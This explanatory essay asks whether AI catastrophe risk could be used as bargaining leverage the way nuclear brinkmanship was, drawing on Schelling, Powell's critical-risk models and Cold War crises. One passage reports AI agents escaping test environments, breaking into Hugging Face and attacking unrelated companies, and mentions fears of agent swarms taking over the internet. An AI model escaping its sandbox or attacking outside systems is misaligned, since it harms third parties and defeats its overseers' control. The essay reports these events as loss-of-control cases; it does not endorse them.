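# Can AI catastrophe risk be used as leverage the way nuclear risk was?

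## What is nuclear brinkmanship, and what would its AI counterpart be?

Nuclear brinkmanship is the practice of deliberately raising the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants, so that the rival gives way first. American strategists worked out the idea in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each acquiring the means to destroy the other and still had disputes to settle. The economist and game theorist Thomas Schelling gave it the form that scholars still use. Adlai Stevenson had already used the word "brinkmanship" to mock his political opponent, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, for speaking of going to the brink of war. Schelling's work may have helped to popularise the term, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017).

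Brinkmanship relies on the risk of a disaster that threatens both sides of a rivalry, and developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now warn that their own work could end in catastrophe. Judging whether a company or a government could use that danger to win concessions first requires understanding how nuclear brinkmanship was supposed to work.

### The threat that nobody believes

A threat influences an opponent only if the opponent expects the threatener to carry it out. But *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) starts from the problem that carrying out a strategic threat usually hurts both sides. The usual remedy is commitment, an arrangement that removes the threatener's choice in advance. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" of this kind. Their presence was supposed to convince Moscow that a war there would draw in the United States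 whether Washington liked it or not.

This remedy works less well between two nuclear powers. American strategists worried most about West Berlin, a Western enclave inside East Germany. They assumed that Soviet armies would win a full-scale invasion of Western Europe and that the Western allies had no way to counter a move on the city (Arms Control Wonk, 2017). A nuclear reply would have meant national suicide, so Moscow had little reason to believe the threat of one. Vagueness does not make the threat credible. Schelling argued that a government that says only that it *may* strike back admits that it still has a choice, and its opponent can guess that the government will hold back when its own cities are at stake.

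Schelling's answer was to put part of the decision beyond anyone's control, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The chance can come from a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer who panics, a government that misreads the other's intentions, or cabinets that decide in a hurry on incomplete evidence. He thought these dangers probably grow as a crisis intensifies. A state that could never credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can therefore still do something that makes one more likely. One of his examples was sending an armoured column to Berlin after a Soviet blockade of the roads. Soviet leaders might be sure that Washington did not want a general war and still doubt that the two governments could keep the fighting from growing into one. They could end that danger by reopening the roads.

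Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that steepens unevenly. A climber on it may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the climber roped to him, and neither the climbers nor anyone watching can tell exactly how great the danger is. At the sharp edge of a cliff, by contrast, a person can decide whether to jump, and a threat to jump is no more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war.

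He used a boat to show that the danger has to be real. Rocking the boat until it might tip is more persuasive than saying "Row, or I'll tip us both over," which nobody would believe. The purest version of the tactic is an imaginary box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off a war if it lands on the wrong number. Its owner tells the rival that the box will run until the rival complies and that nobody can switch it off before then. A run of quiet days would not discredit the threat, just as surviving one turn at Russian roulette does not prove that the game is safe.

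*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2022/23) restates the theory in terms of leverage and resolve. Leverage is the ability to obtain a concession that a rival would not otherwise make. Resolve is how much risk a side will run rather than concede. As the danger rises, the side with less resolve reaches its limit first and gives way, although neither side would choose war.

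Pauly and McDermott also complain that theorists have tended to write as if events simply took over in a crisis. Unless a machine launches missiles automatically, an accident does not start a nuclear war, because a leader still has to decide how to respond. They argue that the element of chance comes from the leader, who may overreact to an accident, lose control of his anger, or misjudge the motives behind something that other people did without orders. On their account, the rival has to fear that a person will make a terrible decision under stress.

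### Who is competing over AI, and what could go wrong

There are two rivalries in AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete to build the most capable systems, and the United States competes with China. Private firms do most of the building, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), which attacks him for his answer, reports that he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins". The largest prize in view is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task.

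The danger that most resembles Schelling's is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human direction, with potentially catastrophic results. Small versions have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its logs and found three cases in which its models had reached the open internet and attacked companies unconnected to the tests. Ivo Daalder's *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* describes these incidents as the point when a theoretical danger became real.

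Neither company's incidents amounted to a catastrophe, and people disagree about how close such events bring us to one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 12 September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. A sceptical reply, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, objects that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. It cites the Manhattan Project physicists, who took seriously the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and calculated, three years before the first test, that it would not. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for loss of control of AI.

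Misuse is a different danger, in which people use a capable AI system to cause harm, for example by building a weapon or crippling a power grid. The culprit may be a third party whom neither competitor controls.

Nuclear brinkmanship compares most directly to the risk of war over AI. If one state feared that another was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, the two could end up in an ordinary military crisis, and Schelling's reasoning about Berlin would largely apply. Loss of control is harder to compare, because the danger would come from developing the technology at all and could harm the developer as well as its rival.

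### The claim that AI is a game of chicken

In September 2026, after Amodei had called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing down, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth considered which Cold War metaphor best fits the AI race (*The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*). He begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Each AI competitor must assume that the other would cheat on a slowdown, so both keep going. When the game is repeated, players can settle into a stable pattern, and Kluth thinks the superpowers did so through deterrence, but he sees nothing stable about AI.

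Kluth therefore prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In the AI version, he writes, the crash could mean extinction. He also compares the situation to two adversaries holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but either can raise the risk of a fire through provocation or carelessness. He likens AI agents that attack other systems unprompted, and AI systems that help build their successors, to matches that make their own sparks and then build flamethrowers.

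Kluth credits the gasoline room to Schelling, but Schelling's own chapter on brinkmanship uses the slope, the boat and the box. The well-known version comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described it in an American television discussion on 20 November 1983 (transcribed in Today in Science History's *Carl Sagan Quotes*). One of Sagan's two enemies has nine thousand matches and the other seven thousand, and each worries about who is ahead. Sagan argued that both had far more than they needed, and that they should get rid of matches and clean up the gasoline. He was making a case for smaller arsenals and did not discuss how one enemy might exploit the danger.

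Kluth's comparison describes the shared danger well, but it is weaker on bargaining because it conflates chicken with the threat that leaves something to chance. In chicken, each driver chooses whether to swerve, and nothing in the game itself is random. Kenneth Payne brings out the contrast in *AI Arms and Influence*: Schelling's boldest advice to the driver was to throw out the steering wheel where the other driver can see it, which leaves nothing to chance.

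The larger gap is that nobody in Kluth's account demands anything. His competitors speed up because each fears losing, and the danger grows as a by-product. A motorist who speeds because he is late for work endangers everyone else, but he is not playing chicken with them. Kluth hopes that Washington and Beijing will treat the problem as a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers joint restraint but will not restrain itself alone. He asks for collective pacing with mutual verification.

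### Brinkmanship, sabotage and racing

"AI brinkmanship" can refer to at least three kinds of conduct, and evidence that one occurs is not evidence that the others do.

Brinkmanship, in Schelling's sense, means raising a shared risk to extract a concession. An AI company might do this by cutting short the safety testing of its next system, making sure its rival knew, and offering to restore the testing once the rival agreed to a pause (a halt or slowdown in training or releasing AI systems). The rival would have a reason to agree because it too would suffer if the system escaped control.

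A state that threatens sabotage is threatening to damage a rival's project deliberately. Under the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack its critical AI infrastructure. This would give the rival a reason to hold back even if AI itself were perfectly safe.

Racing means developing AI faster and less safely than a party would if it had no rival. It can involve the same acts as brinkmanship, such as shortening tests, and it raises the same risk. The difference is that a party practising brinkmanship uses the danger as a bargaining chip. Daalder describes developers who fear the technology and build it as fast as they can because they are afraid that someone else will build it first. Those developers would be relieved if the danger vanished.

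Payne imagines armed AI systems that can escalate a military confrontation by themselves, faster than any human could decide. An owner who switches on such a system and cannot intervene afterwards has left something to chance in Schelling's sense. But this is a different subject from AI catastrophe risk, because the disaster would be a war, with AI as a new source of accidents in it.

### What scholars use the nuclear comparison for

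Leverage from risk has had little place in the academic literature that compares AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. She sorts them by the problem that they address:

- The early governance of a transformative technology. These works study, for instance, the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret, and the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of the 1940s to place atomic energy under international control.
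- International security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence.
- International institutions and agreements, above all the idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.
- Domestic safety regulation, with nuclear power plants and their liability rules as the model.

Across these areas, Hatz finds that the comparison provides concepts for thinking about strategy, helps identify approaches that will fail, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

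Hatz's review comes closest to brinkmanship when it discusses deterrence. Besides Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, she reports that Baum and colleagues suggest rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Both schemes rely on deliberate punishment. She also describes a model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues, which does centre on catastrophic risk, but as something competitors accept in order to move faster. In that model, investing in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. As Hatz presents them, none of these works has a competitor using the danger to make a rival concede.

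That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hatz included only English-language works that recommend ways to govern AI or reduce its risks. A study of how to exploit those risks is unlikely to have qualified.

Hatz's defence of the analogy does not extend to the claim that AI risk can be used as leverage. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that outsiders have difficulty detecting it, that private actors play a large part in it, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison has many uses despite such differences, since we can learn from it that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the claim that AI danger could force concessions as nuclear danger did assumes that the same mechanism would operate in both cases. The differences matter here because a rival that cannot see the danger has no reason to give way to it.

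## How does a shared risk become leverage?

Robert Powell (2003) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that a danger threatening two states equally can still give one of them leverage, because the two usually differ in how much danger they will accept. His argument, which extends Schelling's, answers the doubt that nuclear threats should cancel out if each state can make its rival lose more in any conflict than the rival could gain. Simple algebra shows where the difference in accepted danger comes from.

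### The critical risk

Take two parties in a dispute, A and B, who would both suffer in a disaster. Three quantities matter for each of them:

- *v* is what the party gains if its rival yields.
- *d* is what the party loses if the disaster happens.
- *r* is the probability that the disaster happens before the rival yields.

Yielding counts as zero. A party that stands firm gains *v* with probability 1 − *r* and loses *d* with probability *r*, so standing firm is worth

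(1 − *r*)*v* − *rd*

on average. Standing firm is better than yielding as long as this figure is above zero, which is the case as long as *r* is below *v*/(*v* + *d*). That fraction is the party's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which it still pays to stand firm.

Suppose A would gain 10 from winning and lose 90 in a disaster. Its critical risk is 10/100, or 10%. B would gain 5 and lose 95, so its critical risk is 5%. If both face a 7% risk of disaster, standing firm is worth 9.3 − 6.3 = 3 to A and 4.65 − 6.65 = −2 to B. So B does better to yield, while A does better to stand firm, even though they face the same risk.

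Each side's limit depends on the ratio between the prize and the disaster, so a worse disaster does not in itself give A more leverage. If the disaster were ten times as bad for both, A's limit would fall to about 1.1% and B's to about 0.5%. B would still yield, but at a much smaller risk.

Yielding usually brings a loss too, so Powell adds that loss to the formula. He calls the limit a state's resolve and writes it as (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the gain from prevailing and *s* is the loss from submitting. When *s* is zero, this is the formula above. If B would lose 5 by yielding, perhaps because its leader would be humiliated at home, B's limit rises from 5% to 10% and A's advantage disappears.

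Anything that makes the disaster less terrible for one side also raises that side's limit. Powell wrote just after President George W. Bush ordered a national missile defence, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. If such a system cut A's loss from 90 to 40, A's limit would double to 20%. Powell concluded that the defence would make a small nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down, but that unless it worked extremely well, it would probably also raise the chance of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder in a crisis.

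### An auction in which both sides pay

If A and B know each other's limits, there is no crisis. B knows that A will let the risk go beyond 5%, so holding out would only expose B to some risk before it yielded anyway. B therefore yields at once or never starts the dispute. Powell finds that the same holds when neither side knows the exact limits, as long as both know whose is higher. A then gets its concession without anyone running the 7% risk. Crises happen only when there is real doubt about who would give way first.

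In Powell's simplest model of a crisis, the probability that events have gone out of control rises with time, and each side decides only when to quit. Suppose A would hold on until the risk reached 4% and B until it reached 2%. B quits at 2%, A wins, and both have run a 2% risk.

Powell compares a brinkmanship crisis to an auction in which both bidders, not only the winner, pay the loser's bid, an idea he had already put forward in his 1990 book on nuclear deterrence theory. Each side bids by accepting more risk, and both face the level of risk at which the loser drops out, because the danger then stops growing. A side that is sure to lose therefore does best not to bid at all.

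James Fearon, another political scientist, uses the same image in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that nuclear weapons turned intense conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches into auctions. Size, strength and skill decide a wrestling match, so the stronger wrestler may win even if he cares less about the outcome. In the auction, a state that is losing on the conventional battlefield can still bid by raising the risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares becomes at least as important as its conventional strength.

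Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. But its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and he thinks it plausible that Kim Jong Un cares more about keeping power than any outside government cares about removing him. In Fearon's auction, states bid with nuclear risk. He argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end their vulnerability to nuclear attack, and he does not suggest that they could bid with the dangers of AI itself.

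The bidders in these auctions need not be reckless. A leader may be very reluctant to take each further step and even more reluctant to back down. Evidence that leaders acted cautiously in a crisis therefore doesn't show that brinkmanship was absent. Powell says Richard Betts misunderstood Schelling's strategy when, in a study of nuclear crises, he described it as one in which a state tends to maximise the risk that both sides run.

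### When neither side knows the other's limit

A party's critical risk is the highest risk of disaster it would accept if accepting it guaranteed a win. If the party does not know its rival's critical risk, taking a little more risk only makes the rival somewhat more likely to quit first. So the party holds on until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra chance of disaster, which usually happens well short of its critical risk.

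Powell gives an example in which each state thinks there is an even chance that the most risk the other will accept is 10% or less. A state whose own limit is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. In general, states in his model press harder when they have more at stake, when they think the rival is soft, and when the rival thinks they are tough. The two states run the most risk when the balance between them is hard to read, and less when either one looks clearly stronger.

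These beliefs can let the less resolute side win. Suppose A wrongly thinks B's limit is around 30%, so it decides to quit as soon as the risk reaches 1%. B's limit is really 5%, and it is prepared to hold on until 2%. B wins, although A would have accepted twice as much danger if it had known B's real limit.

In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, Powell (1987) modelled a crisis between states that could destroy each other and lacked full information, to give the notions of resolve and critical risk better foundations in game theory. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), he made each state uncertain of the other's resolve. He concluded that describing brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading, because the most resolute state may not prevail and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to do so.

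A single round of chicken is far simpler than Powell's model, but it gives some idea of how more resolve could hurt. A and B choose at the same moment whether to stand firm, and disaster is certain if both do. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone. In one equilibrium of chicken, both players leave their choice to chance. A will do so only if standing firm and yielding look equally good to it, which requires B to stand firm with a probability equal to A's critical risk, 10%. Likewise, A stands firm with a probability equal to B's critical risk, 5%. B therefore wins 9.5% of the time and A only 4.5%. If A's prize grew, B would stand firm even more often.

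Governments probably don't behave like this. Each player has to choose exactly the odds that leave the other indifferent between standing firm and yielding, and the same game has two other equilibria in which one player always stands firm and the other always yields. Mistaken beliefs are a more plausible reason for the less resolute side to win. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, treat the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken played over time.

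Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, showed that the risk the two sides run in equilibrium does not depend on how fast the danger grows. Powell explains that states care about risk, not time, so if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, both sides drop out sooner. This presumably holds only if both can see the danger growing and have time to quit.

### What a risky step does besides raising the risk

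In the account so far, the parties only wait while the danger grows. Real governments also send ships and mobilise troops, which changes who would win a fight as well as how dangerous the crisis is. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between power and risk, because actions that put pressure on a target also raise the risk. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, observes that standard accounts of brinkmanship leave out the military balance almost entirely, largely by assumption. When he adds the trade-off to his model, the challenger uses less military power the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve.

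In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) models a conventional war in which the risk of a nuclear exchange depends on how long the fighting lasts. Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning the conventional war. Schram assumes that the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where α is a scaling constant, so lopsided wars end quickly and evenly matched wars last longer. A nuclear exchange can end the war at any time, at a constant rate *n*. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. For illustration, if α is 1 and *n* is 0.1, an evenly matched war ends in a nuclear exchange about 2.4% of the time, and a war that the defender has a 90% chance of winning does so about 0.9% of the time.

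When a state tries to exploit the risk of nuclear war, a rival who fears such a war may strike harder to end the fighting sooner. Schram offers this as an explanation of how the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. The risk can also weaken the state that relies on it. In Schram's model, a higher nuclear risk helps deter the challenger by making war worse for it, but it also makes war worse for the defender, who may then need stronger conventional forces to be willing to fight at all.

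### Six conditions for leverage

Powell gives two conditions under which brinkmanship may describe how a conflict plays out. Both sides must consider some outcome worse than giving in, and the steps they take to get their way must raise the risk of that outcome. His model also assumes that there are only two sides, that both know what the dispute is about and how the danger grows, and that the danger grows gradually and stops when one side quits.

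A shared risk must satisfy six conditions to produce leverage. The list combines Powell's conditions with the assumptions above and with points from Schelling and his critics, so it does not come from any one author. Meeting all six does not guarantee winning, because the rival may still be willing to accept more risk.

1. Conceding must be better for the rival than mutual firmness, the outcome in which neither side yields and the disaster may follow. If B would lose as much by yielding as it would in the disaster itself, Powell's formula puts its limit at 100%, and no amount of risk will move it. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma will not move either.

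2. The rival must see the risk. B responds to the danger that it believes in. If the risk is 7% and B thinks it is 2%, B will stand firm, and A will have endangered both of them for nothing. B does not need an exact figure, since Schelling's climbers on their slope do not have one either, but it must be able to tell that the danger is growing and that it might soon be too much.

3. The risk must rise in steps. A's limit is 10%, so A would not begin anything that carried a 50% risk from the first moment, and B knows this. A can only exploit the gap between B's limit and its own, which means that it needs a way to bring the danger to somewhere between 5% and 10%. Small steps also give each side time to learn from the other's persistence. A danger that stays near zero and then arrives all at once leaves B nothing to respond to until it is too late.

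4. The risk must fall when the rival concedes. If the 7% danger remains whatever B does, yielding only adds a lost dispute to the danger. A partial reduction may not be enough. Suppose a 3% risk would remain after B yielded. Yielding would then cost B 0.03 × 95 = 2.85 on average, while standing firm at 7% costs it 2, so B stands firm. Pauly and McDermott state the general rule, which is that a target must expect punishment for defiance and a reward for submission.

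5. The threatener must be able to start and stop the risk without fully steering it. If A alone decides whether the disaster happens, B has little reason to believe the threat. Powell once argued that Schelling's model applies only where escalation is uncontrolled. Pauly and McDermott, who find the element of chance in the leader's own reactions, think this too strict. A threatener with no control at all has a different problem. It cannot offer to reduce the danger, so it has nothing to trade for the concession.

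6. The rival must know what is being demanded, and by whom. The Soviet leaders in Schelling's Berlin example knew what would end the danger. Without a clear demand, B cannot work out what yielding would cost or whether it would help, and may take a rising danger for carelessness or bad luck. B also needs to know who is behind the danger, because a concession to one party is wasted if another is causing it.

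## Did raising the risk work in nuclear crises?

The six conditions describe how brinkmanship would work in ideal circumstances, which no government ever had. A fair comparison with AI should use what happened when governments raised the risk of nuclear war, including cases where leaders misunderstood the danger or the tactic failed.

Three American attempts to raise the risk of nuclear war had mixed results. In 1962 the United States raised the risk openly to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and the Soviet Union removed them. In 1969 President Nixon raised it secretly to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, but the help did not come. In 1973 the United States put its forces on alert to keep Soviet troops out of the Middle East, and the Soviet Union did not send them.

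Schelling called a threat compellence when it is meant to make a rival do something, as in 1962 and 1969, and deterrence when it is meant to prevent something, as in 1973. Pauly and McDermott note that scholars widely regard compellence as harder. No one can observe what the rival would have done without the danger in any of the three cases.

### Cuba, 1962

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) dates the period of high tension from 15 October 1962, when senior American officials learned of the missiles in Cuba, to 28 October, when the two governments reached an agreement. President Kennedy's main move was a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". Stopping ships could not remove missiles already on the island. On the usual reading, which Pauly and McDermott share, the quarantine worked by creating a chance that someone would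 open fire, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing than Kennedy to accept that risk.

Both leaders could see that war was possible, but neither could measure the risk. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later reported that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. Taken literally, that estimate is hard to reconcile with the formula for critical risk. If yielding would leave a leader no worse off, he should accept a one-in-three chance of disaster only if he thinks the disaster is at most twice as bad as the prize is good. Few people would think that of a nuclear war. Kennedy may have had a smaller war in mind, thought that backing down would do him great harm, or remembered the danger as greater than it had seemed. His estimate is good evidence that he was frightened, but not of how likely war was.

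On 27 October several things happened that neither leader had ordered. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and the American fighters that took off in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as standard alert procedures required. American warning radars, which crews had hastily set up to face south, were prone to false alarms. Pauly and McDermott write that such incidents made the crisis seem to be slipping out of control, which is the kind of danger Schelling had in mind.

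The incident aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 was among the most dangerous moments of the Cuban missile crisis, but it probably gave neither side any leverage. American ships were trying to force the submarine to surface, using signals that Washington had already described to the Soviet government. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo, which the Soviet military had loaded in secret. According to later Soviet accounts, which differ in detail, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening on board, so it could not have made either of them more willing to yield.

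Kennedy clearly demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles from Cuba, which Khrushchev could do. The danger fell once Khrushchev agreed, although Kennedy kept the quarantine in place until 20 November while the two sides settled the details. But each leader had only limited control, because he could not be sure that events at sea or in the air would follow his orders to his own forces.

It is less clear how much the danger itself achieved, because Kennedy also publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba and a much larger nuclear arsenal. Even in the best-known success of brinkmanship, then, shared risk is only one of the possible reasons Khrushchev agreed.

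### Nixon's secret alert, 1969

Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to help push North Vietnam towards a settlement. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled him describing a "Madman theory", in which the North Vietnamese would believe Nixon was too angry about communism to restrain himself from using nuclear weapons. Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger to shake his head at a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and say the president was out of control.

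In October 1969 Nixon backed up the performance with a secret nuclear alert. Eighteen B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away at the last minute and circled nearby. The plan was for Soviet intelligence to notice the activity without the American public finding out.

Moscow made no visible concession, and the United States stayed in the war for over three more years. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that the operation had "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was ineffective and dangerous. Pauly and McDermott report that Dobrynin took Nixon's unpredictability as a sign that he was not a strong leader, the opposite of what Nixon intended. The North Vietnamese diplomat Nguyen Co Thach told an interviewer in 1994 that Hanoi had seen through Nixon's threats because American troops were already leaving Vietnam. Thach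 was speaking 25 years later for the side that had won the war, but his explanation fits the theory, because Hanoi could see from the withdrawals that Nixon cared less about the outcome than it did.

The alert also differed from Schelling's climbing example in that the bombers threatened the Soviet Union, while the concession had to come from North Vietnam, which Moscow could influence but did not command. The signal was secret and its purpose unstated, so Soviet leaders had to work out what would satisfy Nixon. He called off the alert at the end of the month, and the danger fell without anyone conceding.

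The real danger in the operation had little to do with Nixon's temper. Untrained crews loaded the bombers at one base, and two B-52s flew so close together that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, later called the operation unsafe. According to the abstract of *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, officials also resisted or ignored some presidential orders and only partly carried out others, while military commanders pursued some with extra vigour because this suited their own organisations. Soviet observers therefore saw a mixture of Nixon's message and his commanders' preferences, and could not separate them.

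Pauly and McDermott identify a deeper problem with the madman idea. If a target believes that a leader is truly irrational, it has no reason to expect him to stop once it gives in. Nixon needed the North Vietnamese to believe both that he might do anything if they refused and that he would keep his word if they agreed.

### The alert of October 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli forces later surrounded an Egyptian army, and the Soviet government suggested that it might send troops to enforce a ceasefire. On the night of 24 October American officials responded with a worldwide military alert, which Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, calls the highest American nuclear alert since the Cuban crisis. He recalls waiting in a missile bunker that night for an order to fire, convinced that it would lead to a full nuclear exchange. Blechman and Hart (1982), in *The Political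 Utility of Nuclear Weapons*, observe that both superpowers took significant military steps even though the nuclear balance should have made them avoid any step that might lead to escalation.

Soviet leaders could hardly miss an alert of that size, and the demand behind it was narrow. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, warned Dobrynin that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the region "in any guise". Dobrynin replied that his superiors were so angry that they wanted to send them. Pauly and McDermott cite this exchange as an appeal to emotion, since Dobrynin was asking Kissinger to fear Soviet anger regardless of Soviet interests. The wording comes from Kissinger's memoirs, and both men were trying to look resolute.

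No Soviet troops went in, and the United States relaxed its alert within days. But it was also pressing Israel to spare the surrounded Egyptian army, which was much of what Soviet leaders wanted, and the United Nations sent a peacekeeping force without troops from either superpower. Soviet leaders could therefore stay out without a serious defeat, and they may never have firmly intended to go in.

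It is also uncertain who was in charge. Blair writes that Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence" and slept while a group of security officials ordered the alert. If so, Soviet leaders trying to judge Nixon's resolve were seeing his staff's resolve instead, and the launch crews also did not know that officials had ordered the alert while he slept.

### The statistical dispute

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often a tactic works, so political scientists have tried counting outcomes across crises. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 20 crises, including Cuba and October 1973. He divided them into 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", or pairs of opposing states, with each pair counted twice, once from each state's side. He found that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win. The result held after he allowed for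 conventional military strength and for the possibility that certain kinds of state are more likely to enter crises. He also found some support for the idea that the side with more at stake tends to win.

His explanation, based on brinkmanship theory, is that a state with a larger arsenal can accept a greater risk of nuclear war because it can destroy more of its opponent's weapons and expects to suffer less. In the formula for critical risk, superiority makes *d* smaller. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* (2018), a later book chapter by Kroenig using a data set of the same size, estimated that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

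*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, reached a very different conclusion in the same issue of the journal. They studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that a demand works best when the threatening state could seize what it wants, or could carry out its threat with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons help with neither. They developed the case further in a 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*.

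The two findings can both be true. Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other and asks which side won, counting successful deterrence as a win. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons at all helps a state to compel others. A larger arsenal might help Washington to resist Moscow, for example, without helping it to extract concessions from a small country that doubts it would ever use the weapons. The political science blog Duck of Minerva hosted a debate between the articles' authors.

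Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev returned to Kroenig's question in *Survivability Not Superiority* and disputed his result. On their view, what matters is whether a state's arsenal could survive an attack and strike back, and having more weapons than its rival adds little.

More refined statistics would not settle the matter, because there have been too few crises. Suppose, hypothetically, that the better-armed side won 16 of 20 independent crises. If arsenals made no difference and each crisis were a coin toss, the probability of a result at least that lopsided in either direction would be about 1%. If another scholar reclassified two of the wins as losses, that probability would rise to about 12%, and most researchers would no longer call the result statistically significant.

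Coding who won a crisis requires judgment. Whether Cuba counts as an American victory, for example, depends on how much weight the missiles in Turkey are given. The crises are also not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union appear in them repeatedly. Listing each pair of countries twice adds rows to the data but no new crises.

Selection bias is another problem. In Powell's model, a state that knows it would give way first avoids the crisis, so the clearest cases of leverage never enter the data. Kroenig's corrections for this are limited by his information about crises that did not happen. Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so it is unsurprising that researchers get different answers when they change the method, choice of cases or coding.

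Sechser and Fuhrmann have a larger sample, but most of their threats involved at least one state without nuclear weapons, so the two sides did not share a nuclear danger. Neither study isolates the effect of deliberately raising a shared risk. Even if Kroenig is right, he has shown that it helps to have less to lose in a nuclear war, not that raising the risk moves a rival who would lose just as much.

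### Where the element of chance comes from

Fuhrmann and Sechser also describe a "brinkmanship myth", arguing that leaders rarely make threats that leave something to chance because they try to keep control in a crisis. Kennedy's decision not to retaliate after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba gives this some support.

Pauly and McDermott reply that critics have been looking for evidence in the wrong place. Since they place the element of chance in leaders' own reactions, a leader who tries hard to keep control can still be a source of danger. They sort the sources of chance into three kinds:

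- **Accidents.** A plane strays or a machine fails, and a leader may overreact.
- **Self-control.** A leader acts in panic or anger, or responds to a false alarm or a mistaken belief about what the enemy intends.
- **Control of others.** A subordinate acts without orders, or a limited attack crosses a line that the enemy takes more seriously than expected.

Psychology matters in all three. Pauly and McDermott cite research finding that angry people are more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fearful people are more cautious. People at the top of organisations also tend to overestimate their control over events. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders see their opponents as more united and disciplined than those opponents really are. Kennedy could have concluded that Moscow had ordered the U-2 shot down. Another president might have bombed the missile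 site in reply, and Khrushchev could not be sure how Kennedy would respond.

This account explains nuclear danger better than one in which events take over, but it explains leverage less well. Pauly and McDermott support it with illustrations, many from wars before 1945, but do not test it against a set of crises. If chance can enter any human decision, it is also hard to name a crisis that would count against the theory.

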